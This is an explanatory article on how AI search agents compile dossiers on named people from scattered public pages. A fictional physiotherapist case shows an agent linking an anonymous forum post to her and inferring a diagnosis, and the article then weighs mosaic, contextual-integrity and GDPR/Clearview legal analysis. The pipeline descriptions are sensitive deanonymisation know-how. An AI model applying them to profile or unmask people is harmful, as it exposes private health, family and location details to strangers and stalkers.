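# Privacy risks when AI agents combine scattered public information about named people

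## How a search agent builds a profile of a person

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out steps with tools such as web search, reading each result before choosing the next step. When asked about a named person, it can search for pages that mention them, work out which pages are about the same person, and merge the contents into a single record, called a profile (or a dossier, if it is long and in prose). The details the agent starts from, typically a name plus an employer or a town, are called the seed.

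People did this work long before language models existed. Investigators call it open-source intelligence (OSINT), meaning investigation that uses only sources open to the public. Alexa Koenig, of the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school, and a co-author count as open source whatever the public can acquire by observation, request or payment, which would include a paid address look-up. They exclude anything that takes a crime or legal process to get, which would rule out a neighbour's email account even if the password is easy to guess.

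Machines can now do more of the labour of profiling a person. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a dossier using only sources anyone can query online. Volunteers who read their own dossiers estimated how long a person would have taken to produce them, and the median estimate was 30 hours.

Research on these systems relies on two measures: precision, the share of the agent's answers that are right, and recall, the share of all the right answers that it finds. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem in terms of sets. Let $G$ be every true fact about a person that can be found in public sources, and $K$ the facts in the profile. Precision is then $|K \cap G| / |K|$ and recall is $|K \cap G| / |G|$. If an agent returns 20 facts, 18 of them true, about someone with 60 true facts in public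 sources, its precision is 90% and its recall is 30%.

Chen and colleagues define their agent's goal as making $|K \cap G|$ as large as possible. Adding a false fact doesn't lower this number, so only checks along the way can protect against errors. Recall is much harder to measure than precision because nobody has a complete list of $G$ for a real person. Chen and colleagues had people check every fact the agent returned, which measures precision but not recall.

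### What a model stores and what it looks up

Training on web text leaves some personal details in a model's parameters, and a prompt can draw them out without a search. A model can also fetch a live page and read personal details there. Chen and colleagues call the risk from stored data endogenous and the risk from retrieved data exogenous, and they criticize most earlier privacy research for dealing only with stored data. Removing a person's details from the training data does not stop an agent from finding them online.

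When a search agent profiles someone who isn't famous, nearly everything in the profile seems to come from search rather than the model's memory. Chen and colleagues gave several models the names and main affiliations of 30 consenting researchers, all first authors at a computer science conference. Without search, GPT-4o offered an average of 3.7 facts per person, none of them correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of the time, and about 7% of its facts were correct when it answered. With search, GPT-4o offered 7.6 facts per person and 71% were correct, but DeepSeek V3 still got under 3% right. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well memorise more. But most people leave much less text behind than a published researcher does, so there is presumably even less about them to memorise.

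Kim, Song and colleagues saw a similar pattern in *When LLMs Go Online*, where they collected the contact details of computer science professors at ten universities, starting with only each university's name. They compared a model without tools, a model with web search, and a model that could also open pages and click buttons. Each added tool improved the results.

### Five pages about Dana Whitlock

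Dana Whitlock is fictional. She is a physiotherapist in a town of 40,000, and five public pages mention her, or appear to.

| Page | Publisher and purpose | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic staff page | Her employer, to reassure patients | Dana Whitlock, physiotherapist, with a portrait; treats running injuries; available Tuesday to Friday |
| Marathon results | The race organiser, for the record | Dana Whitlock, her town, women aged 40–44, finishing time 4:07 |
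| News photo caption | The local paper, to illustrate a story | Dana Whitlock and her daughter Iris, 7, at the reopened Alder Street playground, "two minutes from our front door" |
| Donor list | A multiple sclerosis charity, to thank supporters | D. Whitlock, small gift |
| Health forum | A user named "tapering_again", to get advice | A physio with a seven-year-old; ran a marathon in 4:07 last spring; has since had a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis; has not told her employer |

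Each page reveals little on its own, and no page on the web states that Dana Whitlock has multiple sclerosis. Patients need the staff page. The results list shows only an age band, and the caption shows roughly where the family lives, which the neighbours already know. The forum post is sensitive, but it has no name on it.

Suppose a prospective patient with a bad knee wants to know whether Dana is good at her job, and gives an agent Dana's name and the name of the clinic.

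### From seed to profile

The two published systems that show the stages in most detail are IcebergExplorer, an agent built by Chen and colleagues, and a system that Lin, Pi and colleagues describe in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* and tested only on members of their own team. Some designs divide the work further. For instance, AutoProfiler, presented in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2026), uses four specialised agents to retrieve a user's activity on pseudonymous platforms, process it and write up the profile.

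The seed also helps the agent stay on the right person, since names are ambiguous. Lin and colleagues' system first searches the request for details that distinguish the target from people with the same name, such as an occupation, a place or an alias, and saves them as a fixed reference record for every later stage. Chen and colleagues repeat the seed in each later prompt to keep the search from drifting towards someone else. A face match can also serve as the seed. According to Gulf News' *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, the facial-recognition company Clearview AI is testing a prototype, InquiryIQ, that starts from a face match and searches the web for the person's employers, addresses and associates. Clearview has not released it to police.

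Next the model writes search queries. In IcebergExplorer, it bases them on the seed, the profile so far, notes on what is still missing, and the previous round's queries, which it tries not to repeat. For Dana, the first round would probably find the staff page and the marathon results, along with pages about other people named Dana Whitlock.

A search returns far more than an agent can practically read in full, so IcebergExplorer first scores the short excerpt that comes with each result for relevance to the person, novelty, and promise as a lead. It opens the page only if the sum of the three scores clears a threshold. Because the scores are summed, an excerpt with a weak tie to the person can still get through on novelty, which is acceptable only because a stricter check comes later. From each page it opens, IcebergExplorer keeps the relevant passages, images and links. When a page lacks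 the answer, Kim and colleagues' agent takes the extra step of looking for buttons and tabs that lead deeper into the same site.

Extraction turns these passages into short, separate facts, such as "occupation: physiotherapist". Lin and colleagues' system deliberately extracts more than it needs, because merging facts too early can lose some of them. If one page has a university's full name and another has its acronym, the system keeps both as candidates. IcebergExplorer also extracts facts from photographs. It transcribes any legible text in the background, looks for clues to the location, and picks out the other people in the picture as evidence of relationships.

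Some of the output consists of inferred attributes, which the agent has deduced and no source states, such as Dana having Mondays off. *Social-HUMINT* (2026), which presents a pipeline for LinkedIn and Facebook accounts, separates inferred attributes from stated ones and requires a confidence score and supporting evidence for each. This is good practice, but it is only useful if the final text keeps the labels.

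Next, the agent has to link each page to a person or reject it. IcebergExplorer has the model rate its confidence that a passage concerns the target, and drops passages that score below a threshold. Dana's staff page and marathon result share a full name and a town. The donor list gives only a first initial, so the entry could easily refer to a Derek Whitlock instead. The forum post has no name, so the agent has to link it to Dana by a job, a child's age and a finishing time. Agents do get links wrong. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) that Paleka and colleagues' agent concluded that a Facebook account a family had opened for its cat belonged to the volunteer's sister. The agent also compares each new page with everything already in the profile, so as the profile grows, a page about someone else is more likely to match something in it. *Growing Clusters Lower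 the Bar* (2026) describes this risk for company records.

After linking has determined which pages are about Dana, deduplication merges "physio", "physiotherapist" and "physical therapist" into one entry. This affects accuracy because the system of Lin and colleagues treats a claim as more plausible when several independent sources support it. A business directory that copied the clinic's staff page is not an independent source, so its mention adds no new evidence.

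Sources also contradict each other. For example, an old directory may still list Dana at the regional hospital. *Social-HUMINT* would settle this with a fixed rule that prefers LinkedIn on professional matters and Facebook on personal ones. Lin and colleagues' system weighs how many sources support each value and how well it fits the neighbouring facts, and uses a separate model-based agent for the hard cases. IcebergExplorer compares new evidence with the current profile to decide whether to add a fact, update it to a more recent or more detailed version, or delete it because the evidence refutes it or shows it to be out of date. An update overwrites the old value, so a mistaken update, such as an employer that belongs to another Dana Whitlock, removes the correct value from the profile. Lin and colleagues guard against this by keeping the raw pages, with timestamps, so that a person can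 trace an error back to the stage that caused it.

Last comes the writing. Lin and colleagues' system drafts each part of the report from the stored evidence, checks the claims against that evidence, and redrafts where support is thin. The results can be long. 爱范儿 puts the average dossier from Paleka and colleagues' agent at 12,800 words and 12 photographs. Dana's would be shorter:

> Dana Whitlock is a physiotherapist aged 40–44 who treats running injuries and has Mondays off. She lives within two minutes of the Alder Street playground with her daughter Iris, 7. She runs marathons and has given to a multiple sclerosis charity. She was diagnosed with multiple sclerosis after her last marathon and has not told her employer.

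The patient asked about a knee. No publisher released the information in the final sentence, which is about a named woman and is true only if the forum user really is Dana. In this version, it also reads just like the sentence about running injuries, which came directly from her employer. Chen and colleagues call such conclusions aggregated mosaic information, meaning facts that an agent gets by correlating several sources and that no single source contains.

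The stages run in a loop. After each round, IcebergExplorer's model reviews the profile for gaps and proposes where to look next, and the links it saved from earlier pages join the reading queue. It repeats this up to a fixed number of rounds, whereas Lin and colleagues' system checks whether coverage and quality are good enough and searches again if they are not. Dana's case depends on this loop. The forum post contains neither her name nor the clinic's, so a search on the seed alone would be unlikely to find it. The marathon result supplies a finishing time and the caption supplies a child's age, and once both are in the profile, the agent can use them to find the post.

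### What earlier software left to the analyst

Software for open-source investigation existed well before agents did. SpiderFoot queries many public data sources automatically, and Maltego draws people, organisations and accounts as a network so that an analyst can see the connections. Both are strong on the early stages of an investigation, but Lin and colleagues point out that an analyst still had to recognise that two spellings belonged to one person, remove duplicates, resolve contradictions and write the report. Even collection took skilled labour, because page-scraping tools typically need custom code for each site's layout, as Kim and colleagues note. A language model can read a staff page and a race result without custom code for either.

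Human investigators also have a written standard, OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020). The UN human rights office and Koenig's centre at Berkeley produced it for people who investigate violations of international law. A later explainer, *Berkeley Protocol* (2025), divides the investigation cycle into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. Most of these have a rough counterpart in the agent's stages, and the raw pages that Lin and colleagues keep are a form of preservation. It is doubtful that verification has one, because in the design of Chen and colleagues the same language model scores the excerpt, extracts the passage, rates its own confidence in the match and updates the profile, with a different prompt each time. A misreading at one step could quite easily survive the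 next. Clearview told reporters that a human would have to verify whatever InquiryIQ produced, according to Gulf News.

### Who uses the process, and who else is involved

Many people have ordinary reasons to run a search like this. Recruiters use it to vet candidates, and Chen and colleagues list headhunting firms that screen them automatically and in bulk. Companies use it for due diligence before a deal or an appointment. Thomson Reuters' *AI investigation tool* page advertises CLEAR Investigate, an agent that takes a plain-language question, searches paid databases and the open web, and returns answers with links to the sources. Journalists use open sources too. *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) begins its proposed rules with a ban on hacking, on the grounds that the line between open investigation and unauthorised access blurs faster than people expect. It also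 concedes that stalkers and harassers can use the same methods.

Finding experts is perhaps the most innocent use of a search agent. A conference organiser looking for speakers might ask an agent for the computer science professors at a particular university. The attack that Kim and colleagues tested begins the same way. The two requests could be worded identically, and the stages that follow would also be the same.

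Any such search involves the person searching, the person profiled, the publisher of each page, and the provider of the agent. Chen and colleagues describe the searcher as a stranger who knows little more than a name and an affiliation. They describe publishers as unwitting enablers, such as universities, employers and community groups that post material to promote or record their work, see nothing sensitive in it, and are unwilling to take it down. The person profiled can also be a publisher. Dana wrote the forum post and can perhaps delete it, but the other four pages belong to a clinic, a race organiser, a newspaper and a charity, none of which has any reason to know what the others have posted.

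When the agent runs on a provider's servers, the request, the pages and the finished profile all pass through them, so the provider could in principle notice that a question about a knee has turned into a medical history. If the searcher downloads a model and runs it on their own machines, there is no provider to notice this.

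## Why information that is already public can still be private

The usual defence of profiling is that it uses nothing secret. When France's data protection authority fined Clearview AI in 2022, the company's chief executive replied that it only collects public information, "just like any other search engine", in a statement carried by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Privacy watchdog fines Clearview AI maximum amount for unlawful processing*. Applied to the dossier on Dana Whitlock, the reasoning goes like this:

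1. Each fact in the profile is public.
2. Using a public fact invades no one's privacy.
3. A profile is only a set of such facts.
4. So a profile invades no one's privacy.

Anyone may read the clinic's staff page and the marathon results, so it would be strange if merely reading both wronged Dana.

### What counts as public

"Public" can mean that anyone can access a fact, that most people know it, or that someone meant everyone to have it. The staff page is public in the third sense, because the clinic wants strangers to read it. Anyone can access Dana's marathon time, but hardly anyone knows it. Anyone can access the forum post too, but its writer deliberately left her name off. So the claim that every fact in the profile is public holds only if "public" means accessible. Even then, it is wrong about the statement that Dana Whitlock has multiple sclerosis, which does not appear on any page.

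If "public" only means reachable, it includes even a stolen customer database that someone has copied to an open website, and information that people have tried to withdraw. Chen and colleagues describe cases in which tools built on language models still showed people's profiles, including phone numbers, after those people had deleted the original posts.

A defender can fix the premise by limiting it to facts that somebody lawfully published and has not taken down. The staff page, the race results, the photo caption and the donor list all meet that condition. But the limited premise covers the diagnosis only if the published facts already contain it, and that depends on whether a profile is no more than a set of those facts.

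### Aggregation and the mosaic effect

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, made the best-known argument that combining public details about a person can violate their privacy. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), he treats aggregation as a harm separate from the disclosure of a secret. A stranger learns very little from one purchase or address, but can build a profile of someone from enough of them. People give out such details one at a time, to different recipients, and expect each recipient to know only a little about them. Aggregation defeats that expectation even though nobody has broken a confidence. Solove also points out that the profile can be misleading, since details lose their context when they are compiled, and that institutions then use it to make decisions.

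A critic could propose that the law deal with the decisions people make using a profile, but this would address only some of the harm. If the clinic dismisses Dana because of her illness, that is discrimination however the clinic found out, but the law only helps if someone can trace the decision back to the profile. If a patient reads the profile and books with another physiotherapist, Dana has no grounds for complaint and will never know it happened. She has also lost the chance to choose when to tell her employer, whatever the employer then does.

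Even if anyone could have worked out the diagnosis, as the defender might also say, that doesn't mean anyone had. Publishing the product of two very large prime numbers fixes what the primes are without revealing them, and widely used encryption has long relied on this. Dana's diagnosis doesn't even strictly follow from the public information, since it rests on the agent's guess that "tapering_again" is Dana.

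Pieces of information that reveal little separately reveal a good deal when combined, which lawyers and security researchers call the mosaic effect. Since the 1970s, American intelligence agencies have relied on this idea to withhold documents that look harmless individually, arguing that a foreign analyst could piece them together. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington used the same idea to protect an individual, holding that police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment when they tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. Any passer-by could have seen each trip, but a month of trips shows habits that a single trip doesn't. The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), on the narrower ground that the police had physically attached a device to the car.

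Chen and colleagues give an example in which an agent identifies a researcher from public information. The researcher posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a computer security conference, with the name masked, and mentions that this is a first paper. Another post by the same user praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the region of the user's internet address. The city has only one university, so the agent can infer the institution. The conference has good reason to publish its list of accepted papers, which gives authors in order with their affiliations. The agent searches that list for a first author from the university and recovers the masked name.

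A profile can be harmful without an inference like this. If the agent had never found the forum post, the dossier would still include, on one page, Dana's name, her portrait, the playground two minutes from her front door, her daughter's name and age, and the days Dana is at work. Someone published each of these facts openly, but together they would be useful to a person planning to approach her seven-year-old daughter.

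The weakness of the mosaic idea, that harmless pieces of information can invade privacy once combined, is that it sets no clear threshold. The legal scholar Orin Kerr raised this problem in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), asking how long the police could watch, and with which tools, before a series of permissible observations became a search. Profiles raise the same problem. Two facts about someone are presumably fine and a 12,000-word dossier is presumably not, but aggregation alone gives no principled way to draw a line between them. Which facts are included and who receives them matter more than how many there are.

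### Practical obscurity

In 1989 the US Supreme Court questioned the premise that using a public fact invades no one's privacy. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an organisation that defends journalists' legal rights, had asked the FBI for its criminal history records on the Medico brothers, a Pennsylvania family whose company a state commission had linked to organised crime. According to FIRE's *United States Department of Justice et al. v. Reporters Committee*, the FBI compiles these records, known as rap sheets, on millions of people from information sent by local, state and federal police. The FBI released the files of the brothers who had died but refused to release that of Charles, the last one living, according to the Reporters Committee's own account of the case.

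The Court ruled for the FBI, although arrests and convictions are public events and, according to Free Speech Center's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press*, the correspondent could have got the arrest information at local courthouses. The Court saw a vast difference between records that a diligent person might find in courthouses and police stations around the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The scattered records were practically obscure, and Charles Medico had a privacy interest in keeping them that way. Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, credits the decision with introducing the concept of practical obscurity into freedom of information law.

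The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called the unanimous ruling a "strikingly broad victory for the Government", but its effect on private profiling is much narrower. The Court was interpreting an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies must release. The ruling did not forbid a journalist to build the same record by hand from visits to courthouses, and it would not have stopped an AI agent from building it either.

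If privacy rests on obscurity, and obscurity is only the effort that a search takes, then a tool that removes the effort also removes the privacy, and a court has nothing left to protect. The better reading is probably that the Court recognised an interest Charles Medico already had, and treated the difficulty of the search as evidence that this interest was still intact. On that reading, a tool that makes searching easy threatens the interest but does not end it. The justices seem to have anticipated this threat, since they remarked that computers can store information that people would otherwise have forgotten.

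### People who were never worth investigating

In *Jones*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a person for weeks cost so much that the police rarely did it. The point can be put exactly. Let $v_{ij}$ be what searcher $i$ expects to gain from a profile of person $j$, and let $c$ be what the profile costs to produce. The searcher goes ahead only if

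$$v_{ij} > c.$$

Person $j$ is therefore exposed when at least one searcher puts a value above $c$ on the profile, that is, when $\max_i v_{ij} > c$. If the cost falls from $c_0$ to $c_1$, the newly exposed people are those for whom

$$c_1 < \max_i v_{ij} \le c_0.$$

Nothing about these people has changed. They have published nothing new, and no one has become more interested in them.

Suppose the patient with the bad knee would pay $5 to know more about Dana. Paleka and colleagues' volunteers estimated that a dossier takes 30 hours to make by hand. At $30 an hour, that comes to $900, so the patient would never commission one. Chen and colleagues put the cost of a profile from their agent at under $3, which the patient would pay. The lower price makes little difference for a celebrity or a fugitive, because someone was always willing to pay $900. Nearly everyone else attracts no more than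 passing interest, and the lower price matters most for them.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) defines practical obscurity as the assumption that unmasking someone is possible in theory but too costly to do widely, and concludes that this assumption no longer holds. According to the paper, its AI agents attach names to pseudonymous accounts using the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, but at a lower cost.

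The price of running the agent is only part of $c$, though. The searcher still has to read the result, and acting on it is risky because it may be wrong. Before such software, searching could also be socially awkward. Hiring a private detective to look into a new neighbour means explaining yourself to the detective, and many people would be too embarrassed. Software removes that deterrent along with the fee. The inequality also doesn't distinguish between motives, since $v$ measures a stalker's curiosity in the same units as a parent's worry. It predicts that many more people will be searched for, but not how many of those searches will do harm.

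### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology at Cornell Tech, offers an account of privacy that can distinguish the stalker from the parent. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the later book *Privacy in Context*, she replaces the division between public and private facts with the norms of each setting, such as medicine, work or friendship. These norms govern who may share what with whom, and a flow of information respects privacy when it fits them. When a patient tells a doctor about a rash, for example, the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's boss, whether or not the rash is a public fact.

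Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information travels. The forum post and the dossier carry the same diagnosis, and they differ like this:

| Parameter | Forum post | Agent's dossier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Dana, as "tapering_again" | An agent she has never dealt with |
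| Recipient | Forum users who might give advice | A prospective patient |
| Subject | A physio with no name | Dana Whitlock of a named clinic |
| Type of information | Her own account of a diagnosis | A deduced diagnosis, beside her workplace, home area and child |
| Transmission principle | In confidence of anonymity, in exchange for help | On request, without her knowledge |

Every row changes. But when the agent tells the patient that Dana treats running injuries, almost nothing changes except the sender, because the clinic published the page for prospective patients. So under this account, one sentence of the dossier is objectionable and another is acceptable, which is what most people would want, and the judgment doesn't depend on how many facts the dossier contains.

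Chen and colleagues apply the same framework and argue that the use violates the transmission principle, because publishers released information for a limited purpose and a stranger used it for another. They also offer some evidence that people feel this is wrong. They analysed the comments on a widely shared social media post about a search tool that had assembled information on students, and most of the relevant comments expressed concern, often mixed with helplessness. People who comment on an alarming post are not a random sample, so this shows that the reaction exists but not how common it is.

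The serious objection to contextual integrity is that norms change. If everyone starts using AI agents to research their physiotherapists, the practice becomes normal, and the theory appears to justify whatever people have got used to. Nissenbaum answers that established norms should be presumed right, but that a new practice can displace them if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Knowing whether a physiotherapist is qualified serves healthcare. It is hard to see how knowing the physiotherapist's own diagnosis does, unless the illness affects treatment, and people will disagree about when it does. Applying the test therefore takes a lot of judgment, and the theory doesn't specify who should exercise it.

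### Speech, journalism and safety

Some people defend the use of public facts on principle rather than for profit. Eugene Volokh, an American scholar of free speech, argued in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (2000) that a right to control information about yourself is in practice a right to stop other people from talking about you. If the patient tells a friend that Dana has Mondays off, the patient is stating a true fact, and a rule against that would be strange in a free country. The US Supreme Court moved some way towards this view in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), when it struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of records about doctors' prescriptions and treated creating and spreading information as speech. Anyone who wants to restrict profiles in the United States has to address that ruling.

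Journalism depends on aggregation even more than gossip does. A reporter might combine a company register, a property record and a list of donors to show that a minister's cousin won a contract. Practical obscurity has already hindered such work. The correspondent in the 1989 case was investigating the Medico company's dealings with a corrupt congressman, but the Court held that the law exists to show what the government is doing, and that Charles Medico's arrests would not show this. Schulz notes that this was a narrow view of the public interest. Face search has also helped journalists. According to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), journalists in Germany used a tool similar to Clearview's, which led to the successful end of a decades-long search for a domestic terrorist. Germany's governing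 parties then proposed letting the federal police use such databases, and legal scholars objected that this would breach the constitution and EU law.

People also have a strong case for looking up someone they are about to meet, such as a woman checking a man before a first date or a family checking a lodger. Companies and rich people could always pay for investigations, but cheap agents also make them available to people who couldn't, some of whom are at more risk than any company.

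A rule against combining public facts would be far too broad, and a rule based on the searcher's purpose would be hard to apply, because a stalker can claim to be doing a safety check. A rule limiting which kinds of information can be combined would be somewhat easier to apply. A woman checking on a man before a date needs to know that he is who he says he is and whether he has a record of violence. She doesn't need his medical history or the name of his child's school, and the rule would also withhold those facts from a stalker posing as her. It would still allow most safety checks, but it would work less well for journalism, because a reporter often can't say in advance which fact will matter.

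### Hard cases

Politicians give up much of their privacy by taking office. Their votes, donors, business interests and past statements all bear on whether people should trust them with power, and voters and reporters are supposed to put these facts together. But politicians give up privacy only in matters that bear on their role. That would include a minister's undeclared shareholding but normally not the eating disorder of a minister's child, even if both could be pieced together from public web pages. Health is disputed because an illness that affects a president's capacity is the public's business, an ordinary one isn't, and the president's staff will tend to call any illness ordinary.

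The strongest argument against privacy for a job applicant is economic. Richard Posner, a judge and a founder of the economic study of law, argued in *The Right of Privacy* (1978) that people who conceal discreditable facts about themselves are like sellers who conceal defects in their goods. An employer deciding whether to hire Dana would value knowing about her multiple sclerosis, which is why American disability law forbids employers to ask about disabilities before making an offer. An agent that reports the diagnosis answers a question the employer may not ask, whereas one that only checks that her licence is real does not.

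A single public fact can do harm even when it isn't combined with others. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.*, decided three months after the Medico case, a sheriff's department had mistakenly left a rape victim's full name in a report in its press room, and a local newspaper printed it. The woman testified that a man then called her mother's house and threatened to rape her again, and that she moved and changed her phone number. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper because it had lawfully obtained a true fact from the government. That may be the right rule for the press, but the woman lost her privacy through the use of a public fact, which makes it very hard to believe that such use invades no one's privacy.

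Unlike Iris Whitlock, who is seven and posted nothing, some people posted the facts themselves, and whether a profile wrongs them depends on how they did it. Somebody who campaigns under their own name as a patient with multiple sclerosis has chosen a wide audience, so a profile that mentions the diagnosis does them no wrong. Dana chose an audience for her diagnosis but withheld her name, so she never published what the agent reports, which is that the diagnosis is hers. Someone who wrote a post under their real name at nineteen, for a few dozen friends on a site that anyone could read, falls between these two cases. It seems fair to expect that person to have accepted the risk that a stranger would read the post. It seems less fair to expect them to have accepted the risk that a machine would combine it with everything they have done since, because that risk did not exist when they wrote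 it.

### How European and Californian law treat public data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, with no general exception for information that is already public. "Identifiable" includes people who can be identified indirectly, so a forum post that points to one physiotherapist in one town may well be protected. Chen and colleagues therefore understate the GDPR's scope when they write that it still ties protection to explicit identifiers such as names.

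In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the GDPR's predecessor that data protection law applied even to material already published, because otherwise a state could remove people's protection simply by publishing their data. The case involved two Finnish companies that had taken tax records that Finland makes public, printed the incomes of more than a million people, and offered a service that returned a person's figures to anyone who texted that person's name. The companies said they were journalists, but Finnish courts found that republishing the records wholesale was not journalism, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted this in 2017.

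In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice reasoned that searching a person's name gives any internet user a structured overview of that person's life that would otherwise be very difficult to put together. A Spaniard could therefore ask Google to remove a link to an old newspaper notice about his debts, even though the newspaper lawfully kept the notice online. The court made an exception for cases where a person's role in public life gives the public a strong interest in finding the page. Clearview's comparison of itself with Google therefore helps it less than it might seem to, because Google itself can be required to remove links to public pages.

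Under the GDPR, an organisation that compiles profiles needs a legal basis for doing so. Profilers rarely have consent, so they usually have to rely on "legitimate interests". The interest must be genuine, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interest must be weighed against the person's rights, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. Health data needs a further justification, such as the person having "manifestly" made it public, which would be hard to argue for Dana's anonymous post. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that the same protection covers data that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, such as a spouse's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation, so a diagnosis is protected even if an agent deduced it.

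An organisation that gets data from somewhere other than the person must also tell the person, normally within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A recruiter who had profiled Dana would have to write to her. This adds work to each search and means the search is no longer secret.

These rules don't bind the patient with the bad knee, because the GDPR exempts what a private individual does in the course of a purely personal or household activity. The exemption ends if the patient posts the dossier online. In 2003 the Court of Justice refused the household exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had put up web pages about her colleagues, one of which mentioned a colleague's injured foot. The exemption also doesn't cover companies that provide the means for household processing, so the agent's provider can be liable for a search even when the person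 who requested it is not.

The California Consumer Privacy Act takes the opposite approach. It gives residents rights over their "personal information" but excludes "publicly available" information from that term. The exclusion covers government records and information that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the general public. The photo caption and the race results would probably fall outside the Act, and the words of the forum post might too, since anyone could read them.

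The exclusion has two limits. It does not cover biometric information, such as face scans, that a business collects without the person's knowledge. And in 2022 California's attorney general advised that an inference a business draws to build a profile is personal information even when it comes from public sources. If courts agree, and if Dana lived in California, the Act would protect the agent's conclusion about her health but not her race result, which is close to Solove's position. However, the Act applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, so it would not apply to a curious patient.

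### The decisions against Clearview AI

Clearview AI took the "already public" argument further than any other company and faced the most regulators. It copies photographs of faces from open websites, computes a numerical template of each face, and stores the template with the page's address. A customer uploads a photograph and gets back the matching pictures and links. *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022), from the French authority CNIL, is the most fully reasoned decision against the company.

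The CNIL first had to show that the GDPR applied to Clearview, an American company with no office in Europe. The regulation applies to such a company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU. Clearview returns photographs, links and sometimes metadata, such as where a picture was taken, but no written account of the person. The CNIL held that the result was still a behavioural profile, mainly because the links lead to social media accounts and news articles that reveal a person's habits, tastes and opinions. It counted this as monitoring even though Clearview assembles the profile only when a customer asks, because the customer can repeat the search later and see what has changed. An AI agent that writes out what the linked pages contain seems to fit the description of behavioural profiling better than Clearview does.

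The CNIL's reasoning about Clearview comes close to applying contextual integrity as law. It stated that the law gives "no general authorisation" to reuse personal data just because it is publicly accessible, especially when the people concerned don't know. The CNIL granted that people who put photographs online can expect strangers to look at them occasionally, but said they cannot reasonably expect the pictures to feed a facial recognition system that most of them have never heard of, run by a company they have no relationship with. It found that Clearview had only a commercial interest, which was not enough to outweigh these concerns.

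People who tried to use their rights had little success. One complainant needed seven letters and more than four months to get a partial answer about her own data. IAPP's *Greek DPA imposes 20M euro fine on Clearview AI* reports that the Greek case also began when a woman could not get access to her data. EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* says the Dutch authority also found that Clearview had failed to inform people that it held data on them, a finding relevant to anyone who profiles people.

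| Country | Outcome | Later developments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | €20 million fine (2022) | No challenge by Clearview |
| Greece | €20 million fine (2022) | No challenge by Clearview |
| France | €20 million fine (October 2022) | Further €5.2 million for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine and four orders (May 2024) | No objection, so no right of appeal |
| Austria | Finding of illegality | Criminal complaint (October 2025) |
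| United Kingdom | £7.5 million fine (May 2022) | Appeal heard in October 2026 |

The fines have had no obvious effect. According to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), Clearview says it has collected more than 60 billion images, three times the number in the French decision. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable, as Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024) reports. The privacy group noyb says that Clearview ignores the EU authorities and that the authorities have found no way to make it pay. noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria because prosecutors can go after managers personally.

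Clearview offered the CNIL no defence and did not challenge the other EU decisions, so no opposing lawyer has tested those authorities' reasoning. That reasoning also relied heavily on biometrics, which a text-based agent may not use. The statement about publicly available data would apply to such an agent unchanged, but the balance of interests might be different for, say, a firm that checks the qualifications of medical staff.

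Clearview has fought only in Britain. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*. It held that monitoring behaviour does not require a human watcher and can consist of automated collecting and sorting with a view to later profiling, even by someone else. The court sent the fine back to the lower tribunal, so no British judge has yet decided whether Clearview broke the law.

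Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The company denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour and says that an order to delete its data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It also argues that its work for foreign governments falls outside British law. The campaign group Privacy International replies that only states can claim such an immunity and that the appeal must fail if Clearview itself does the monitoring (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The court had not published a judgment by early December 2026. If the Upper Tribunal's reading stands, a foreign company whose agent collects pages about people in Britain will find it hard to argue that British law does not apply to it.

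## Record linkage: deciding whether two pages describe the same person

The clinic's staff page lists a physiotherapist named Dana Whitlock, and the marathon results list a runner with the same name and town. Before an agent can add the runner's age band to the physiotherapist's profile, it has to decide whether the two records describe the same person, which is called record linkage.

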